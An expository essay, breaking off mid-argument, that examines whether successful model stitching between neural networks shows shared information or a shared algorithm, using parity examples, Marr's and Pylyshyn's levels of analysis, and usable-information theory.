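# Does a successful model stitch show a shared algorithm or only shared information?

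## What model stitching is, and the four-step inference drawn from it

Model stitching is a method for comparing two trained neural networks. A researcher joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trainable connection, then measures how well the combined network does the task. If it performs about as well as the second network does on its own, the two networks are considered compatible at the point where they were joined. Researchers have used the method since the mid-2010s, mostly on image classifiers. Many have taken compatibility as a sign that the two networks represent their inputs similarly, and some also as a sign that they compute their answers similarly. Researchers disagree about how far a successful stitch supports these conclusions, and the disagreement depends on details of the procedure.

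### Layers, activations and frozen weights

The networks in question are chains of functions. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies some simple nonlinear function, and hands the result on. A network with $L$ layers is then the composition

$$f = f_L \circ f_{L-1} \circ \dots \circ f_1 .$$

A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, uses "representation" in its usual sense, to mean one layer's activations over a whole set of inputs. Weights are the values that training changes. An optimiser adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Freezing weights means holding them at their trained values while training something else.

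Training starts from random weights set by a seed, so two runs that differ only in the seed end with different weights. There is no reason for the fifth unit of a layer in one network to match the fifth unit of the same layer in the other, so comparing activations unit by unit is nearly meaningless. Klabunde and colleagues sort the alternatives into two families. Representational measures compute a statistic of the two sets of activations that ignores harmless differences such as the order of the units. A well-known example is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the similarities between inputs in one layer match those in the other. Functional measures compare the networks' outputs. Stitching is a slightly odd functional measure because it operates on activations in the middle of the network but is judged by the output. In *Similarity and Matching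 of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) phrase the question behind stitching as "can network B achieve its task using the representations of network A?"

### Building a stitched model

Call the network that supplies the early layers the sender, $A$, and the network that supplies the late layers the receiver, $B$. (Papers also speak of a source or bottom model and a target or top model.) Cut the sender after layer $\ell$ and keep $A_{\le \ell}$, everything from the input up to the cut. Cut the receiver after layer $m$ and keep $B_{>m}$, everything from there to the output. Usually the two networks share an architecture and the cuts fall at the same depth, though neither condition is essential. Between the halves goes one new layer $s$, the stitch, which turns the sender's activations into a list of numbers of the size that $B_{>m}$ accepts. The stitched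 model is

$$B_{>m} \circ s \circ A_{\le \ell} .$$

All the weights of $A$ and $B$ stay frozen, and training changes only $s$.

The stitch is nearly always affine, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. In a convolutional image network, a layer's activations form a grid with a list of channel values at each position. The stitch is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map to the list at every position, so it can mix channels but cannot move information between positions. In a transformer, the stitch applies the same affine map to every token. When the two layers' grids differ in size, Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, first resize the sender's grid by interpolation. A stitch between two layers of 64 channels has 64 × 64 weights and 64 constants, or 4,160 parameters, while the networks themselves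 typically have hundreds of thousands or millions.

The stitch is deliberately simple. Without a stitch, even two copies of one network would be incompatible if someone had shuffled the units of one copy. With a very powerful stitch, or if we also retrained the receiver's late layers, almost any sender would work, because the new training could solve the task from scratch. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), whose set-up later papers adopted, report in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that retraining the late layers can fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one. They present the affine stitch as a compromise between these extremes. In convolutional networks, one can also fold it into a neighbouring layer, so that the stitched model has the same architecture as the two original networks.

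The measure of success is the stitching penalty. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss or error rate on the task and $\mathcal{S}$ the family of permitted stitches. Then

$$\text{penalty} = \inf_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}\big(B_{>m} \circ s \circ A_{\le \ell}\big) - \mathcal{L}(B),$$

where the infimum is the lowest loss that stitches in the family can reach or approach. Nobody can search the whole family, so in practice researchers train one stitch by gradient descent on the training set and estimate the penalty on test data. If the intact receiver misclassifies 7% of test images and the stitched model 9%, the penalty is two percentage points. A penalty of zero means that the swap cost nothing, and a negative one that the hybrid beats the receiver.

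Success therefore means a penalty of zero or below. Bansal and colleagues define the penalty the same way, but write that the sender's layers are at least as good as the receiver's if it is "non-negative". The word appears in both the preprint and the conference version, but it must be a slip, since taken literally it would pass every stitch that did worse than the receiver. The rest of their paper treats lower error as better. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, state the criterion correctly in terms of accuracy, requiring the stitched model to equal or exceed the receiver. Many papers are more lenient and count a small positive penalty as success, without a fixed cut-off, so the actual figure is worth checking.

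### Two objectives for training the stitch

The formula for the penalty leaves open how to find a good stitch. Csiszárik and colleagues distinguish two ways, which differ in what the stitch has to achieve. Task-loss stitching trains it to make the stitched model's final answers correct:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \mathcal{L}\big( B_{>m}(s_\theta(A_{\le \ell}(x))),\, y \big) \Big].$$

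Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the adjustable numbers in the stitch, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss on a single example. Each training step runs an image through the sender's early layers, the stitch and the receiver's late layers, compares the output with the label, and passes the error back through the frozen receiver to adjust $\theta$. Csiszárik and colleagues mostly used the receiver's own output probabilities in place of $y$, so that the hybrid learns to imitate the receiver. They also tried true labels and found the two variants very highly correlated.

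Direct matching asks for something else. The stitch has to reproduce the activations that the receiver itself would have had on the same input:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x} \Big[ \big\| s_\theta(A_{\le \ell}(x)) - B_{\le m}(x) \big\| \Big].$$

The fit no longer uses labels or the receiver's late layers. With an affine stitch, it is a linear regression with a closed-form solution. If the rows of a matrix $X$ hold the sender's activations on a set of inputs and the rows of $Y$ hold the receiver's, the best linear map in the least-squares sense is $X^{\dagger}Y$, where $X^{\dagger}$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse. The researcher runs the mapped activations through $B_{>m}$ only after the fit, to measure accuracy.

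The task-loss objective does not include $B_{\le m}$, the receiver's own early half. It rewards correct answers, whether or not the activations that produce them resemble the ones the receiver normally has.

The two objectives also give different results in practice. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched pairs of networks that had the same architecture but different seeds. They used a ten-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and an Inception V1 on the face dataset CelebA. Task-loss stitching came close to the receiver's accuracy in most places, and its worst case, after the first convolutional layer of ResNet-20, still kept 80% of that accuracy. Direct matching did clearly worse. Accuracy collapsed at several layers, although it held up fairly well at many others. They got their most stable results by starting task-loss training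 from the direct-matching solution, and Balogh and Jelasity do the same.

### How stitching became evidence of similarity

The method goes back to Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They asked whether networks with different parameters capture different visual information or only appear to. They called two representations $\phi$ and $\phi'$ equivalent if there is a map $E$ such that $\phi'(x) \approx E\,\phi(x)$ for every image $x$, and they were chiefly interested in simple maps. This definition describes direct matching, but they found $E$ by minimising the classification loss of the stitched network, which is task-loss stitching.

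Lenc and Vedaldi had a practical reason for the switch. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, they looked for maps that compensate for a vertical flip of the image, and tried both kinds of objective. From the third convolutional layer onwards, the task loss gave much lower classification error, while fitting the features directly gave lower reconstruction error. They remark that good reconstruction of features does not always predict good classification. So since the first paper, the definition of equivalence and the training of the stitch have used different criteria.

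Their receiver was AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Its first guess was wrong 43% of the time, a measure called top-1 error. One sender had a similar structure and the same training images. Another was trained on MIT Places, a collection of scenes, and a third on a mixture of the two. When the identity map replaced the stitch, passing the sender's activations to the receiver unchanged, the error was above 99%. Trained stitches reduced it to the following levels.

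| Layer of the cut | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on Places | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Conv2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| Conv3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| Conv4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| Conv5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

The sender's training data hardly matters at the first two layers. At the fifth, using the Places network as the sender lowers the receiver's accuracy by 22 percentage points, though the hybrid still performs far better than chance. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first layers are generic image codes, interchangeable and hence equivalent, and that later layers are more specific to their task.

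Bansal and colleagues turned this into a much broader argument. They contrast two extreme pictures of training. In the "snowflakes" picture, every successful network is different inside, and swapping parts between networks fails. In the "Anna Karenina" picture, all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations, so the early layers of one should plug into another with little loss of performance. They call two networks of the same architecture stitching-connected if they can be stitched at every layer with a low penalty, and they conjecture that almost all networks produced by ordinary training on the same data distribution are stitching-connected to one another.

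The evidence for the conjecture comes from pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10. The two networks in each pair had the same architecture but different seeds. The architectures were ResNet-18 at three widths, the much deeper ResNet-164, a plain convolutional network and a vision transformer. Stitching the networks in each pair at a range of depths raised the error by at most about 3%. Networks with disjoint training sets gave a similar result.

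In a harder test on ImageNet, the receiver was a ResNet-50 with ordinary supervised training. The senders had the same architecture, but all their layers except a final linear classifier had learned from images without labels. Senders trained with each of three such self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SwAV and DINO) could be stitched to the supervised receiver with at most about 5% extra error. Even when a sender had learned from poor labels, which only separated animals from objects or were partly random, the first half of its layers worked as well in a normal CIFAR-10 network as that network's own. Bansal and colleagues also report that senders with more data, width or training time can improve a weaker receiver.

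They argue, in part, that stitching ignores differences that do not matter. Suppose someone appends 1,000 random numbers to every activation vector of a layer. CKA between the old and new versions falls, though nothing of substance has changed, while a stitch gives the extra numbers zero weight. They believe something similar happens between real networks. For a SimCLR sender and a supervised receiver on CIFAR-10, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, yet the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. The argument is good, but it assumes that whatever the stitch can discard does not matter to the person comparing the networks. It may well matter to someone who wants to know how a network reaches its answer.

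All these results might be due to learning by the stitch rather than to what the sender has learned. Bansal and colleagues checked this by using an untrained network with random weights as the sender. The penalty was high, especially at later layers. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, ran the same control on all 256 ordered pairs of 16 small ResNets and again found low accuracy nearly everywhere. The exceptions were cuts close to the input, where, they suggest, the stitch can easily undo the little that a few random layers have done. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) includes the same control in its formal treatment, as a gauge of "unwanted learning" by the stitch.

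The control shows that an affine stitch cannot make a good classifier out of deep random features. Bansal and colleagues claim much more. They write that stitching connectivity is not trivial, because two networks of identical architecture "but very different internal representations, would fail to be stitching connected". If that is true, a successful stitch at every layer shows that the internal representations are not very different. But the control tests only one kind of difference, since an untrained network has learned nothing. The closest their experiments come to a sender that has learned something else is a network trained on completely random labels. Its early layers did fall short, but that network, too, may simply have lacked what the receiver needed. A proper test of the claim would use two networks that both do the task well and are known to do it by different internal means,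 and the paper has no such pair.

### From a low penalty to a shared algorithm

Getting from a low stitching penalty to the conclusion that two networks compute their answers in the same way takes four steps.

1. The stitched model works, so the sender's layer carries what the receiver needs for the task.
2. So the stitch has recreated the receiver's usual internal state.
3. So both networks rely on the same input cues.
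4. So both networks run the same algorithm.

Each conclusion is stronger than the one before, and someone can accept any of them and deny the next without contradiction, so each step needs its own support. Authors seldom write out all the steps, and words like "similar" and "equivalent" can describe every conclusion, which makes it easy to move from one to the next without arguing for it.

Smith and colleagues give the example of two networks that classify photographs of birds, one by the bird's shape and the other by its plumage. Suppose the early layers of one network stitch into the other with no penalty. Step 1 is to conclude that the sender's activations at the cut distinguish the species well enough for the receiver's late layers to classify them. This is the most modest reading, and some recent work stops there. *KLAS* (2026), which uses stitching to trade accuracy against compute,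 takes high functional similarity to imply that the sender has enough task-relevant information for the receiver, even where the geometry of the two representations differs. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) formally ties successful stitching to whether the sender's layer holds all the task information that the receiver's layer holds. Evidence for this step must include a check, such as a test with an untrained sender, that the information did not come from the stitch.

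Step 2 is the claim that the stitch's output, $s(A_{\le \ell}(x))$, equals the output of the receiver's own early layers, $B_{\le m}(x)$. This claim concerns the form of the activations as well as their content. Lenc and Vedaldi's definition of equivalence requires this equality. Bansal and colleagues are more careful in their formal section, where they say that a successful linear stitch turns the sender's representation into the receiver's only in the subspace that matters for low loss. They drop this qualification when they conclude that internal representations are "essentially the same". Supporting step 2 requires comparing the two sets of activations, because the accuracy of the output does not show how far apart they are. Hernandez and colleagues and Balogh and Jelasity all doubt that the two sets generally agree.

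Step 3 moves from the inside of the networks back to the input cues they use. An input cue is a feature that a network's answer depends on, such as shape or plumage, so changing the cue changes the answer. Bansal and colleagues come close to this step when they note that the low penalties for their self-supervised senders agree with earlier findings that self-supervised and supervised networks have a similar texture-shape bias, meaning a similar tendency to go by an object's surface or by its outline. Those findings came from separate tests of the networks' behaviour, so the stitch was not the only evidence for the step. Smith and colleagues reject what they describe as a common belief in the field, that representations which align functionally must capture similar information. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also warns that standard stitching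 can wrongly indicate similarity. The natural evidence for this step is how the networks behave on inputs where the cues disagree, such as a bird with the shape of one species and the plumage of another.

The last step concerns computation. An algorithm here means the intermediate quantities a system computes and how each depends on the others, described at a stated level of detail. Two bird classifiers might both rely on plumage but use different algorithms. One could work out the colours of the wing, breast and crown separately and then look for a known combination, while the other added up the amount of each colour over the whole bird. Bansal and colleagues raise this issue when they observe that a large network could in principle fit its training data in many ways, and that these might "compute the classification decision in different ways". They take the success of their stitches as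 evidence that ordinary training favours solutions with essentially the same internal representations. This would resolve the issue only if networks with the same representations, in the sense of a low penalty, also performed the same computation. A penalty is a difference between two error rates, and neither rate measures the intermediate quantities or what depends on them. Evidence for the last step has to come from a method that does measure them, and it also requires an account of when two networks count as running the same algorithm.

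## What it means for two networks to run the same algorithm

Computing the parity of three bits $x_1, x_2, x_3$ is a task small enough that one can write out everything a network does between input and answer. The parity is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose two networks both compute it without error.

Network A adds the three bits in a single step. It stores the count $c = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ as a one-hot vector, with one position for each possible count from 0 to 3. The position for the actual count holds a 1 and the others hold 0. The network then outputs "odd" if the 1 is in the position for 1 or 3.

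Network B keeps a running exclusive-or. The exclusive-or of two bits, written ⊕, is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. B first computes $u = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and carries $x_3$ forward unchanged. It then computes $u \oplus x_3$, which is the parity.

| Input $x_1x_2x_3$ | A: count $c$ | A: one-hot vector | B: $u$ | B: $x_3$ | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
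| 010 | 1 | 0100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 2 | 0010 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 2 | 0010 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 2 | 0010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 3 | 0001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Function, information and algorithm

A and B have the same input-output function because they give the same answer on all eight inputs. Two real image classifiers with equal accuracy usually make some different mistakes, so in practice "same function" means close agreement over a stated set of inputs.

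Running the same algorithm is different from having the same information at a given layer. Two networks have the same information at a layer when the activations of either network there determine those of the other, so inputs that give identical activations in one also do so in the other. This is not true of A and B at their middle layers. The inputs 001 and 010 both give a count of 1 in A but different values of $u$ in B, while 000 and 110 give identical activations in B but different ones in A. Both layers still determine the parity, so they carry the same information about the answer. In discussions of stitching, "the same information" often means only this weaker relation.

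Two networks run the same algorithm when their intermediate quantities, and the way those quantities depend on each other, match at a stated level of detail. If the description includes the output, the networks also compute the same function. They can still have different information at a given layer, because one might compute an intermediate quantity, such as a count, in its third layer and the other in its seventh. Networks with the same information at a layer can also run different algorithms. For example, any two networks that pass the raw input bits through their first layer unchanged have identical information there, whatever they do next.

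### Marr's levels and Pylyshyn's strong equivalence

Long before anyone stitched networks, cognitive scientists wanted to know whether a computer model that gives the same answers as a person also reaches them in the same way. In his 1982 book *Vision*, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for analysing an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its input and output, and the procedure it uses to turn one into the other. The implementational level concerns how physical parts carry out that procedure.

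A and B are alike at Marr's computational level but appear to differ at his algorithmic level. Two copies of A with their one-hot positions in different orders differ only in implementation. But Marr's scheme does not settle how finely to divide a procedure. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) point out that his levels are not levels of organisation, which place a whole above its parts. One can describe the same process at the algorithmic level in three steps or three thousand.

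The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn addressed this problem of grain in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems have "weak equivalence", in his terms, if their input-output behaviour is the same, and "strong equivalence" if they also produce that behaviour by the same algorithm. To make strong equivalence definite, he needed to specify a functional architecture, the set of operations that a system performs as single steps. He held that "every algorithm implicitly presumes some functional architecture", which leaves no neutral way to describe a process. If the parity of three bits were itself a basic operation, neither A nor B would have any intermediate quantities to compare.

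Choosing the basic operations is hard. Pylyshyn, drawing on Newell and Simon's work on human problem solving, warned that they can be too large or too small. If they are too large, the essential work may happen inside one of them, and the description will leave it out. Individual steps look arbitrary when the operations are too small, because a higher-level plan determines those steps. A list of A's weights is too fine-grained in this way. The count is implicit in the list, but a reader could easily go through all of it without noticing that the network counts.

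Pylyshyn also proposed a partial test that does not require knowing the architecture in advance. If two systems run the same algorithm, the resources they use, such as steps or time, should vary in the same way with the properties of the input. His example is looking up a symbol in a table by hash coding. On a machine that can fetch a symbol by its name, the number of steps hardly depends on the size of the table. On a Turing machine, which stores its symbols along a tape, the number of steps needed to emulate the same procedure grows with the square of the number of entries. He called this match in resource use complexity equivalence, and considered it necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence.

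The test does little to distinguish feedforward networks, because they perform the same operations on every input and so have a flat profile. Since Pylyshyn allowed any unbranching series of operations to count as one operation, A, B and a lookup table with eight rows are all complexity-equivalent. Network researchers can record every intermediate value, whereas psychologists have had to rely on evidence such as processing times and verbal reports. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, a philosophical essay, argues that such evidence cannot be used to choose between computational models unless the states in the models correlate with types of brain state. The difficulty for network researchers is deciding which recorded values count as steps of an algorithm.

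### Why the question needs a level of detail

Computer science has not settled when two programs express the same algorithm. The logician Richard Shore listed finding a precise definition among the problems for the twenty-first century, though he called it "probably pie-in-the-sky". Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no satisfactory definition exists, even for ordinary deterministic programs that proceed in small steps.

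Their first example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. In the usual textbook version, each step divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder. In a version closer to Euclid's own text, each step subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Starting from 18 and 48, the division version goes through (12, 18) and (6, 12) to reach the answer, 6. The subtraction version goes through (18, 30), (18, 12), (6, 12) and (6, 6) to reach the same answer. Most mathematicians would call both the Euclidean algorithm, but someone programming a processor that cannot divide has good reason to call them different. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions become a single program.

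Blass and colleagues attribute some of this disagreement to individual judgement, but more of it to purpose. Someone who will run a program cares about its running time and memory, while a mathematician who wants to extend Euclid's method from whole numbers to polynomials cares about the idea behind it, which carries over even though the arithmetic changes. They conclude that no single notion of sameness serves every purpose. Gurevich and Huggins (1998) had already expressed this view in the title of their paper, *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder*.

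Even when the purpose is fixed, the boundary between algorithms may be unclear. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing the pile into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and then merging the stacks in pairs. With one paper per stack, this is mergesort. With the whole pile in a single stack, it is insertion sort, which textbooks treat as a different algorithm. But a small change in stack size seems like an implementation detail, and a series of such changes leads from one algorithm to the other with no obvious point where the algorithm changes. So "same algorithm" may not be a transitive relation.

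Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, study when two networks share an interpretation, meaning a simplified causal description of how a network computes its answer. They prove that if the level of detail can be chosen freely, any two networks with the same outputs on a task share an interpretation, because a description with a single step from input to output fits both. If any level of detail is allowed, then, saying that two networks run the same algorithm means only that they compute the same function.

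Whether two networks run the same algorithm depends on the level at which they are compared. The entry *Algorithms, equivalence of* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics allows an equivalence to cover only the results of a computation or also its history. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are a particular kind of history. Under this definition, two differently written programs for the identity function on Booleans express the same algorithm. Such definitions are usable, but a claim that two networks "compute the same way" is incomplete unless it specifies the level of comparison.

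Whether the parity networks A and B run the same algorithm depends on which quantities the description includes. They do if it includes only the three bits and the parity, but not if it also includes the middle stage. A's count depends on all three bits and stays the same when bits 1 and 3 are exchanged. B's $u$ depends only on the first two bits, so the same exchange can change it, as the inputs 001 and 100 show. No relabelling turns one set of quantities into the other, because the count does not determine $u$, and $u$ and $x_3$ together do not determine the count. An interchange intervention, which swaps these quantities between inputs, reveals the difference in behaviour. Even so, a mathematician could reasonably describe both networks as adding modulo 2, with A dropping the multiples of 2 at the end and B dropping them along the way. Under that description, the case is much like the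 two versions of Euclid's algorithm.

For three bits, the level of description at which A and B agree is close to trivial, but larger tasks have coarse levels that are still informative. Sun and Toneva hand-coded transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their procedures sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 variants of each procedure, all at least 96% accurate, and scored pairs of procedures from 0 to 1. A high score means that variants of the two procedures are indistinguishable by the similarity of their internal activations. The score averaged 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between the sorting and the counting procedures. So the sorting networks are partly alike, which fits the view that they share a strategy but carry it out differently.

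### The halves that a stitched model leaves out

Whatever level one chooses, showing that two networks run the same algorithm requires comparing how they compute. A stitch cuts network $A$ after layer $\ell$ and network $B$ after layer $m$. Comparing the early parts, $A_{\le \ell}$ and $B_{\le m}$, tests whether both networks compute their representations at the cut in the same way. Comparing the late parts, $A_{>\ell}$ and $B_{>m}$, tests whether they use those representations in the same way.

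The stitched model $B_{>m} \circ s \circ A_{\le \ell}$ contains only one member of each pair, since it omits the sender's late layers and the receiver's early layers. The receiver's early layers affect the stitching penalty only through the intact receiver's error rate, which serves as the baseline. The sender's late layers do not affect the penalty, so replacing them with layers that do something different would not change any result with that network as sender.

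Suppose two networks both have a one-hot encoding of the number of ones among three input bits at the cut. One network gets this count by adding the bits, while the other sorts the bits so that the ones come first and finds where they end. After the cut, one network looks up whether the count is odd, while the other subtracts 2 if the count is 2 or more and outputs the remainder. A stitch that passes the count on unchanged has zero penalty in either direction. This correctly shows that the two layers are interchangeable, but the networks use different procedures both to compute the count and to process it afterward.

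Direct matching, which trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own activations, does use the receiver's early half, but only its output. In the example, the two early halves have identical outputs, so the match is perfect and does not reveal the difference between adding and sorting.

### Whether success at every layer closes the gap

A defender of the inference can reply that researchers can test more than one cut. Bansal and colleagues call two networks stitching-connected only if the penalty is low at every layer. With a cut after each layer, only one layer of computation lies between neighbouring cuts, which seems to leave little room for the networks to perform the task differently. Adding and sorting take place over several layers, so a cut partway through might well reveal the difference.

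Success at every layer is stronger evidence than a single successful stitch. For instance, if the sender did most of its computation later than the receiver, stitches at the middle layers would tend to fail, because the receiver would have few layers left to make up the missing computation. Even without stitching, though, two accurate networks built as chains of layers must both carry enough information for their answers at every depth, because the rest of each network computes the answer from the current layer's activations alone. Successful stitches also show that an affine map can put the sender's activations into a form that the receiver's remaining layers can use.

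That can happen without a shared algorithm. Take a sender that finds the parity before the first cut, by looking up the input in a table, and then copies the answer $p$ forward through all its remaining layers. Let the receiver be any network that computes parity in several stages. Pick one even input and one odd input, and call the receiver's activations on them at some layer $a_0$ and $a_1$. The stitch

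$$s(p) = a_0 + p\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

is affine. It hands the receiver's late layers the activations of the chosen even input whenever the parity is even, and those of the chosen odd input whenever it is odd. The stitched model is then always right. The same construction works at every layer, so the penalty is zero throughout, whether the receiver counts, keeps a running exclusive-or or does something else entirely.

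A stricter test would also require neighbouring stitches to fit together. Write $f^A_{\ell+1}$ and $f^B_{\ell+1}$ for the next layer of each network, and cut both at the same depth. Translating the sender's activations $a$ and then applying the receiver's next layer should give the same result as applying the sender's next layer and then translating:

$$f^B_{\ell+1}\big(s_\ell(a)\big) = s_{\ell+1}\big(f^A_{\ell+1}(a)\big).$$

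Ordinary stitching does not check this, because researchers train each stitch separately. The copying sender would pass such a check anyway if its stitches used the same two inputs at every depth. In the stitched models, the receiver performs only the computations it would perform on those two inputs, so stitching does not test what it does on the other six.

Comparing the activations of both networks directly, over all their layers, is more demanding than measuring a penalty, and Sun and Toneva work out what such a comparison can guarantee. Their measure $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the error in predicting each network's activations linearly from the other's, with all layers taken together. They bound the distance between two interpretations as follows:

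$$d_{\text{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + \text{error terms}.$$

Here $d_{\text{interp}}$ measures how far apart the two sets of networks that implement the interpretations are. Each $\kappa$, called interpretive compression, is the largest distance between two networks that implement the same interpretation. When the description is coarse, very different networks can implement it, so $\kappa$ is large and the bound is loose even if $d_{\text{repr}}$ is zero. In their experiment with lists of ten numbers, similarity of activations did separate sorting from counting, but they had 100 variants of each known procedure to compare against. Someone who stitches one sender to one receiver has no such reference set, and a low penalty does not even establish that $d_{\text{repr}}$ is small.

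## What information a successful stitch certifies

A trained stitch and the receiver's late layers are both fixed functions, so if a stitched model gives different answers for photographs of a cat and a truck, the difference must have come through the sender's activations. This firmly supports step 1 of the inference, that the sender's layer carries what the receiver needs for the task. But "carries" can mean several things, and a low penalty supports some of them much better than others.

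### Shannon information and usable information

Let $Y$ be the correct label of a random input and $Z$ the activations of some layer on that input. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees $Z$. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who sees $Z$ and can do unlimited computation. The difference is Shannon's mutual information:

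$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z).$$

A classifier that outputs probabilities has a cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log$ of the probability it gives to the correct label. No classifier that reads only $Z$ can have an expected loss below $H(Y \mid Z)$. The stitched model reads only the sender's activations, $Z_{\text{send}}$, so if its expected loss is $\mathcal{L}$, then

$$I(Z_{\text{send}};Y) \ge H(Y) - \mathcal{L}.$$

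With ten equally common classes, $H(Y)$ is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. A loss of 0.3 bits on new images then guarantees that the sender's layer has at least 3 bits of information about the label.

This guarantee requires no assumptions about the networks, but it is nearly uninformative. By the data processing inequality, no layer can have more mutual information with the label than the raw pixels it is computed from. An untrained network keeps all of the pixels' information about the label as long as its random layers never map two different images to the same activations. Yet Bansal and colleagues found that untrained senders stitch badly at deep layers, so the penalty must depend on something narrower than Shannon information.

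Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a narrower quantity. They give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, where the public key is known. The encrypted text determines the plain text, so both have the same mutual information with any label, but no practical reader could predict the label from the encrypted version. Their solution is to specify which predictors the observer may use. For a family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, they define

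$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[Z](Y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z).$$

Here $f[Z](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the correct label after reading $Z$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest expected loss that any predictor in the family achieves when it reads nothing. Usable information is how much seeing $Z$ lowers the family's best expected loss. The family must include predictors that ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. If the family includes every possible predictor, the formula reduces to Shannon's.

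With a smaller family, computation can create usable information. Decrypting a message creates it for a human reader, and a network's early layers create it for a linear classifier. Xu and colleagues also prove that one can estimate usable information reliably from samples if the family is not too rich, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate for high-dimensional activations.

Parity shows how much the format matters. Three bits drawn uniformly at random determine their parity, so they have one bit of mutual information with it. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the logistic regressions, which turn an affine function of the input into a probability. The parity is uncorrelated with each of the three bits, so the best logistic regression always outputs one half, and the usable information is zero. Storing the count of ones as a single number from 0 to 3 does not help, because that number is also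 uncorrelated with the parity. Storing the count as a one-hot vector keeps the Shannon information the same but makes the whole bit usable, since the parity is the sum of the entries for 1 and 3.

### Perfect stitches and conditional information

Antonio Almudévar and Alfonso Ortega apply these ideas to stitching in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. They begin with Shannon information and a notion from probability theory, the Markov blanket. The sender's layer is a Markov blanket between the receiver's layer and the label if

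$$I(Z_{\text{rec}};Y \mid Z_{\text{send}}) = 0,$$

which means that an observer who already has the sender's activations learns nothing more about the label from the receiver's. Two layers are functionally similar, in their terms, if this holds in both directions.

They then call the sender perfectly stitchable into the receiver if some stitch gives the stitched model the same loss as the intact receiver. Their proof also accepts a lower loss. Their first theorem is that perfect stitchability and the Markov blanket condition are equivalent if the family of stitches is rich enough to approximate any function and the receiver's head, meaning its layers after the cut, is Bayes-optimal. A Bayes-optimal head outputs the true probability of each label given $Z_{\text{rec}}$, so its loss is exactly $H(Y \mid Z_{\text{rec}})$.

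A Markov blanket allows a perfect stitch. To see why, suppose the stitch takes each sender activation, picks at random one of the activations the receiver has on inputs with that sender activation, and passes it to the head. Under the blanket condition, this substitute predicts the label as well as the receiver's real activation does, so the expected loss stays the same. Choosing the best substitute for each sender activation instead gives a deterministic stitch that does at least as well.

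The proof has a gap in the other direction, which is the one that matters for interpreting a successful stitch. A perfect stitch implies that $H(Y \mid Z_{\text{send}}) \le H(Y \mid Z_{\text{rec}})$. This inequality does not establish the proof's conclusion that the receiver's layer adds nothing to the sender's, because two layers can leave the same uncertainty about $Y$ and still contain different information about it.

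Suppose the label consists of two independent random bits. The sender's layer contains only the first bit, and the receiver's layer contains only the second. The receiver's head takes one number for each bit, where +1 or −1 gives the bit's value and 0 means no evidence. In the intact receiver, the head gets 0 for the first bit and ±1 for the second. A linear stitch from the sender instead gives it ±1 for the first bit and 0 for the second. The intact receiver and the stitched model both have a loss of one bit and choose the right class half the time, so the stitching penalty is zero. Yet the two layers share no information, and together they determine the label exactly.

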